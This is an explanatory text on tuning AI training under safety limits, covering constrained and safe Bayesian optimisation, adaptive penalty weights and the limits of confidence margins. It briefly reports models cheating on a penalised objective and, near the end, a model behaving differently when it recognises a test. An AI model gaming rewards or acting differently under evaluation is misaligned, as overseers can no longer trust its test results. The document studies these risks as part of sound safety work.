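Some training methods include a confidence requirement from the start. Safe RLHF maximises a learned helpfulness score while keeping the average of a learned harm score below a limit. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), a later method, HC-RLHF, replaces this limit on the average with a guarantee that holds with high confidence.

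### Searching under a limit

A search can use the same idea to choose settings. Gelbart, Snoek and Adams (2014), in *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints*, extended Bayesian optimisation to limits that can be measured only with noise. Their method fits one surrogate for usefulness and another for safety. A setting *x* is acceptable if

P(*x* meets the limit) ≥ 1 − *δ*

where the developer chooses *δ*, for example 0.05. If the safety surrogate predicts a failure rate of 4% with a standard deviation of 1 point, the probability of meeting a 5% limit is 84%, so the setting is not yet acceptable. It may still be worth another run. The rule for choosing the next setting is

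criterion(*x*) = expected improvement(*x*) × P(*x* meets the limit)

Expected improvement measures the likely gain over the best acceptable setting so far. The search multiplies it by the chance of meeting the limit and runs the setting with the highest score. A setting with an expected improvement of 0.4 and a 90% chance of meeting the limit scores 0.36, while one with an expected improvement of 1.5 and a 20% chance scores 0.30, so the search runs the safer setting. If no setting is acceptable yet, there is no baseline for measuring improvement, so the search runs the setting most likely to meet the limit.

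Safety tests usually produce counts, such as 8 failures in 250 prompts. Gelbart and colleagues show how to model such data with a surrogate whose predictions always stay between 0 and 1, unlike those of an ordinary Gaussian process. When the surrogate is used to model a training recipe, it also has to allow for variation between training runs.

The tolerance *δ* limits the developer's uncertainty about whether a recipe's average failure rate meets the limit, not the share of runs that exceed it. Suppose the developer knows that the average is 4.5%. It certainly meets the 5% limit, yet 31% of runs exceed that limit if their standard deviation is 1 point. To limit the share of such runs, which is called a chance constraint, the developer could fit the safety surrogate to a high quantile of repeated runs instead of their average.

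Usefulness and safety may also need separate tests that take very different amounts of resources. Gelbart and colleagues first choose a setting with the combined criterion, then pick the test that gives the most information, per unit of resources, about which acceptable setting is best. Running whichever test has the larger expected improvement can keep the search away from unexplored settings, because neither test alone can produce an improvement when both safety and usefulness are unknown.

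For a language model, both tests require a trained checkpoint, so this choice saves training runs only if one already exists. It could still save effort when one test needs human experts and the other is automatic.

Gelbart and colleagues tested their method by tuning 11 hyperparameters of a network that reads handwritten digits. They limited the network to one million weights and counted a breakdown in training as violating a second limit. They compared their method with an ordinary Bayesian search that recorded every violation as a 90% error rate. The search with separate limits did better over five repetitions, probably because sudden jumps to 90% are hard for a surrogate to model. This supports using a separate surrogate for runs whose training breaks down.

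### Keeping every trial within the limit

Constrained Bayesian optimisation is designed to find an acceptable final setting, but it may test unacceptable ones along the way. *Safe Bayesian optimisation* is designed to keep every trial within the limit. *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2022) describes its use on accelerators where a bad setting can interrupt the particle beam or damage equipment.

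The search starts from a setting known to be safe. After each trial, it updates a surrogate for every safety signal and computes the *safe set*, which contains the settings that satisfy

upper confidence bound of each safety signal ≤ limit − margin

It then tries the setting in this set with the highest upper confidence bound for performance. Sometimes it instead tries a setting at the edge of the set, because a safe result there allows the set to grow. The version the researchers recommend also limits the size of each step.

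Kirschner and colleagues explain that the margin is necessary because the surrogate predicts the average safety signal, and a single measurement can be higher. Training variance creates the same problem. Suppose a surrogate predicts an average failure rate of 3.5% for a recipe, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points for that prediction. The 95% upper bound for the average is 4.3%, below a 5% limit. But if runs vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the bound for the next run is 3.5 + 1.645 × √(0.5² + 1²), or 5.3%. A margin of about 1 point would keep this recipe out of the safe set.

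The researchers tested their method on a proton accelerator with 224 safety signals. They tuned five magnets at low beam intensity, from a deliberately poor starting point. Two methods without a safe set triggered beam interruptions, at steps 12 and 19. The versions with a safe set and a margin triggered none, and they reduced beam losses to about the same level as the best unrestricted method.

Kirschner and colleagues tuned 16 magnets at full intensity with an earlier version of their method that had no margin and merged all 224 signals into one. One search that was supposed to be safe triggered an interruption. They suspect that the merged signal changed too abruptly for the surrogate, or that noise pushed a signal over its limit. Another version finished twice without an interruption. The experiment shows that the approach can work, but it included too few searches to estimate how often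 it fails.

Jiang and colleagues found that cheating fell steeply as the penalty weight changed. A surrogate that smooths out this fall could likewise include a penalty weight in the safe set even though cheating at that weight is high.

Most training does not need every trial to be safe. Constrained optimisation is enough if the developer keeps an unsafe checkpoint in an isolated test environment and then deletes it, because its failures harm nobody. A guarantee that every trial is safe matters when a trial can itself do damage, for instance when a model learns while serving real users or operating real equipment. Even then, the developer shouldn't rely on the surrogate alone, since one unusual run can exceed every bound. Limiting what the model can do during training also protects against such a run.

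### Penalty weights that adjust during training

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes setting penalty weights by hand and keeping them fixed as common practice in fine-tuning large models. The alternative is to choose a limit and let the training algorithm adjust the weight, called a *Lagrange multiplier*:

new *λ* = max(0, *λ* + step size × (measured failure rate − limit))

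The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes this multiplier as a learned penalty for violating the limit. The penalty rises when the model fails too often and falls when the model is safer than the limit requires.

The penalty weight can oscillate even without noise. The model becomes safer as the weight rises, but the weight keeps rising until the failure rate falls below the limit. By then the penalty is too strong, so the weight falls and the model becomes less safe again. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) shows this in a simple mathematical problem, where each pair of updates multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + *a*²), and *a* depends on the step size. At *a* = 0.1, the distance grows by 64% in 100 pairs of updates.

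The average over all steps can still approach the solution, but a developer normally releases the model from the last step. Whether that model meets the limit then depends on when training stops.

Li and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter language model, using the reward and harm scores from Safe RLHF. They replaced each violation in the update with twice the current violation minus the previous one. If the violation falls from 3 points to 2, the algorithm responds as if it were already 1, and stops raising the penalty weight sooner. This version met the limit with competitive rewards, while the standard method ended with worse safety. They deliberately chose large steps that make the standard method unstable, so the result doesn't show how common this instability is in ordinary training.

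*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives another explanation that doesn't involve noise. For a fixed model, the objective for the weight *λ* is *λ* × (limit − cost), which is linear in *λ*. The best weight is therefore the highest allowed if the cost is above the limit, and zero if it is below.

Noise makes the problem worse because the weight adds up past measurements, including their errors. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) analyse this effect in *Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making*. For example, suppose a model fails exactly 5% of the time, the limit is 5%, and each update measures the failure rate on 64 answers. Each measurement has a standard error of 2.7 percentage points. Suppose too that the weight can fall below zero and the model doesn't react to changes in it. If the step size is 0.1 per point, the accumulated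 error after 100 updates has a standard deviation of 0.1 × 2.7 × √100 = 2.7. A real model does react, which partly pulls the weight back, but two runs of the same recipe can still train under quite different penalties.

Ignoring results below the limit does not solve this, because the weight then rises after each unlucky batch and never falls. In the same example, it would rise by about 11 over 100 updates, even though the model is exactly at the limit throughout. Averaging several batches reduces the noise, but the average includes scores from earlier versions of the model, so the weight reacts later. Liu and colleagues instead move the weight only part of the way towards a target at each update. They report steadier weights and fewer violations on optimisation, allocation and ranking problems.

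In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often simulated vehicles broke a cost limit during training with the standard update and two alternatives. *PID control* also responds to the size of the current violation and its trend. *ADRC* estimates disturbances such as noise and corrects for them, while tightening the limit gradually. The table gives the share of violations with two training algorithms, PPO and TRPO.

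| Task and algorithm | Standard update | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarPush, PPO | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| CarPush, TRPO | 55% | 45% | 29% |
| RacecarGoal, PPO | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| RacecarGoal, TRPO | 64% | 49% | 34% |

Better updates helped, but every method broke the limit often during training. Results also varied, with reported spreads of up to 25 points. An adjustable weight doesn't remove the need for tuning, because ADRC has settings of its own. Changing one of them from 0.01 to 1 raised violations on RacecarGoal from 20% to 70%.

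Runs of the same recipe can also differ in safety. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) reports results from four seeds on a control task. In every run, one of the method's adjustable weights reached its maximum by about update 200 and stayed there, yet the sustained rate of meeting the constraint ranged from 67% to 84%.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable weight with a fixed penalty that applies only when the expected cost is above the limit. Errors no longer accumulate, but the algorithm still has to estimate the cost. For a model exactly at the limit, noise in that estimate would switch the penalty on in about half of the batches.

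### What a margin cannot cover

An upper confidence bound accounts for chance variation but not for systematic error in the test. Suppose a judge finds harmful answers to 3% of 4,000 prompts. The 95% upper bound is 3.4%, which is below a 5% limit. But if the judge misses half of all harmful answers, the true rate is 6%, which is above the limit. The developer can use human labels to estimate the share of harmful answers the judge misses, and should include the uncertainty of that estimate in the margin.

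The test may also leave out some kinds of prompt. If a model fails on 3% of harmful requests made in single messages but on 30% of those spread over long conversations, it will pass a test that has only single messages. If a tenth of the harmful requests it receives are spread over long conversations, its overall failure rate is 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 30%, or 5.7%.

A model may behave differently when it can recognise a test. Its test results could be accurate and repeatable but a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use. Adding more prompts of the same recognisable kind would not help. The developer would have to make the test harder to distinguish from real use, or check what the model does after release. Kirschner and colleagues similarly warn that no method can guarantee the safety of their accelerators if the system behaves in a way that the algorithm does not account for.
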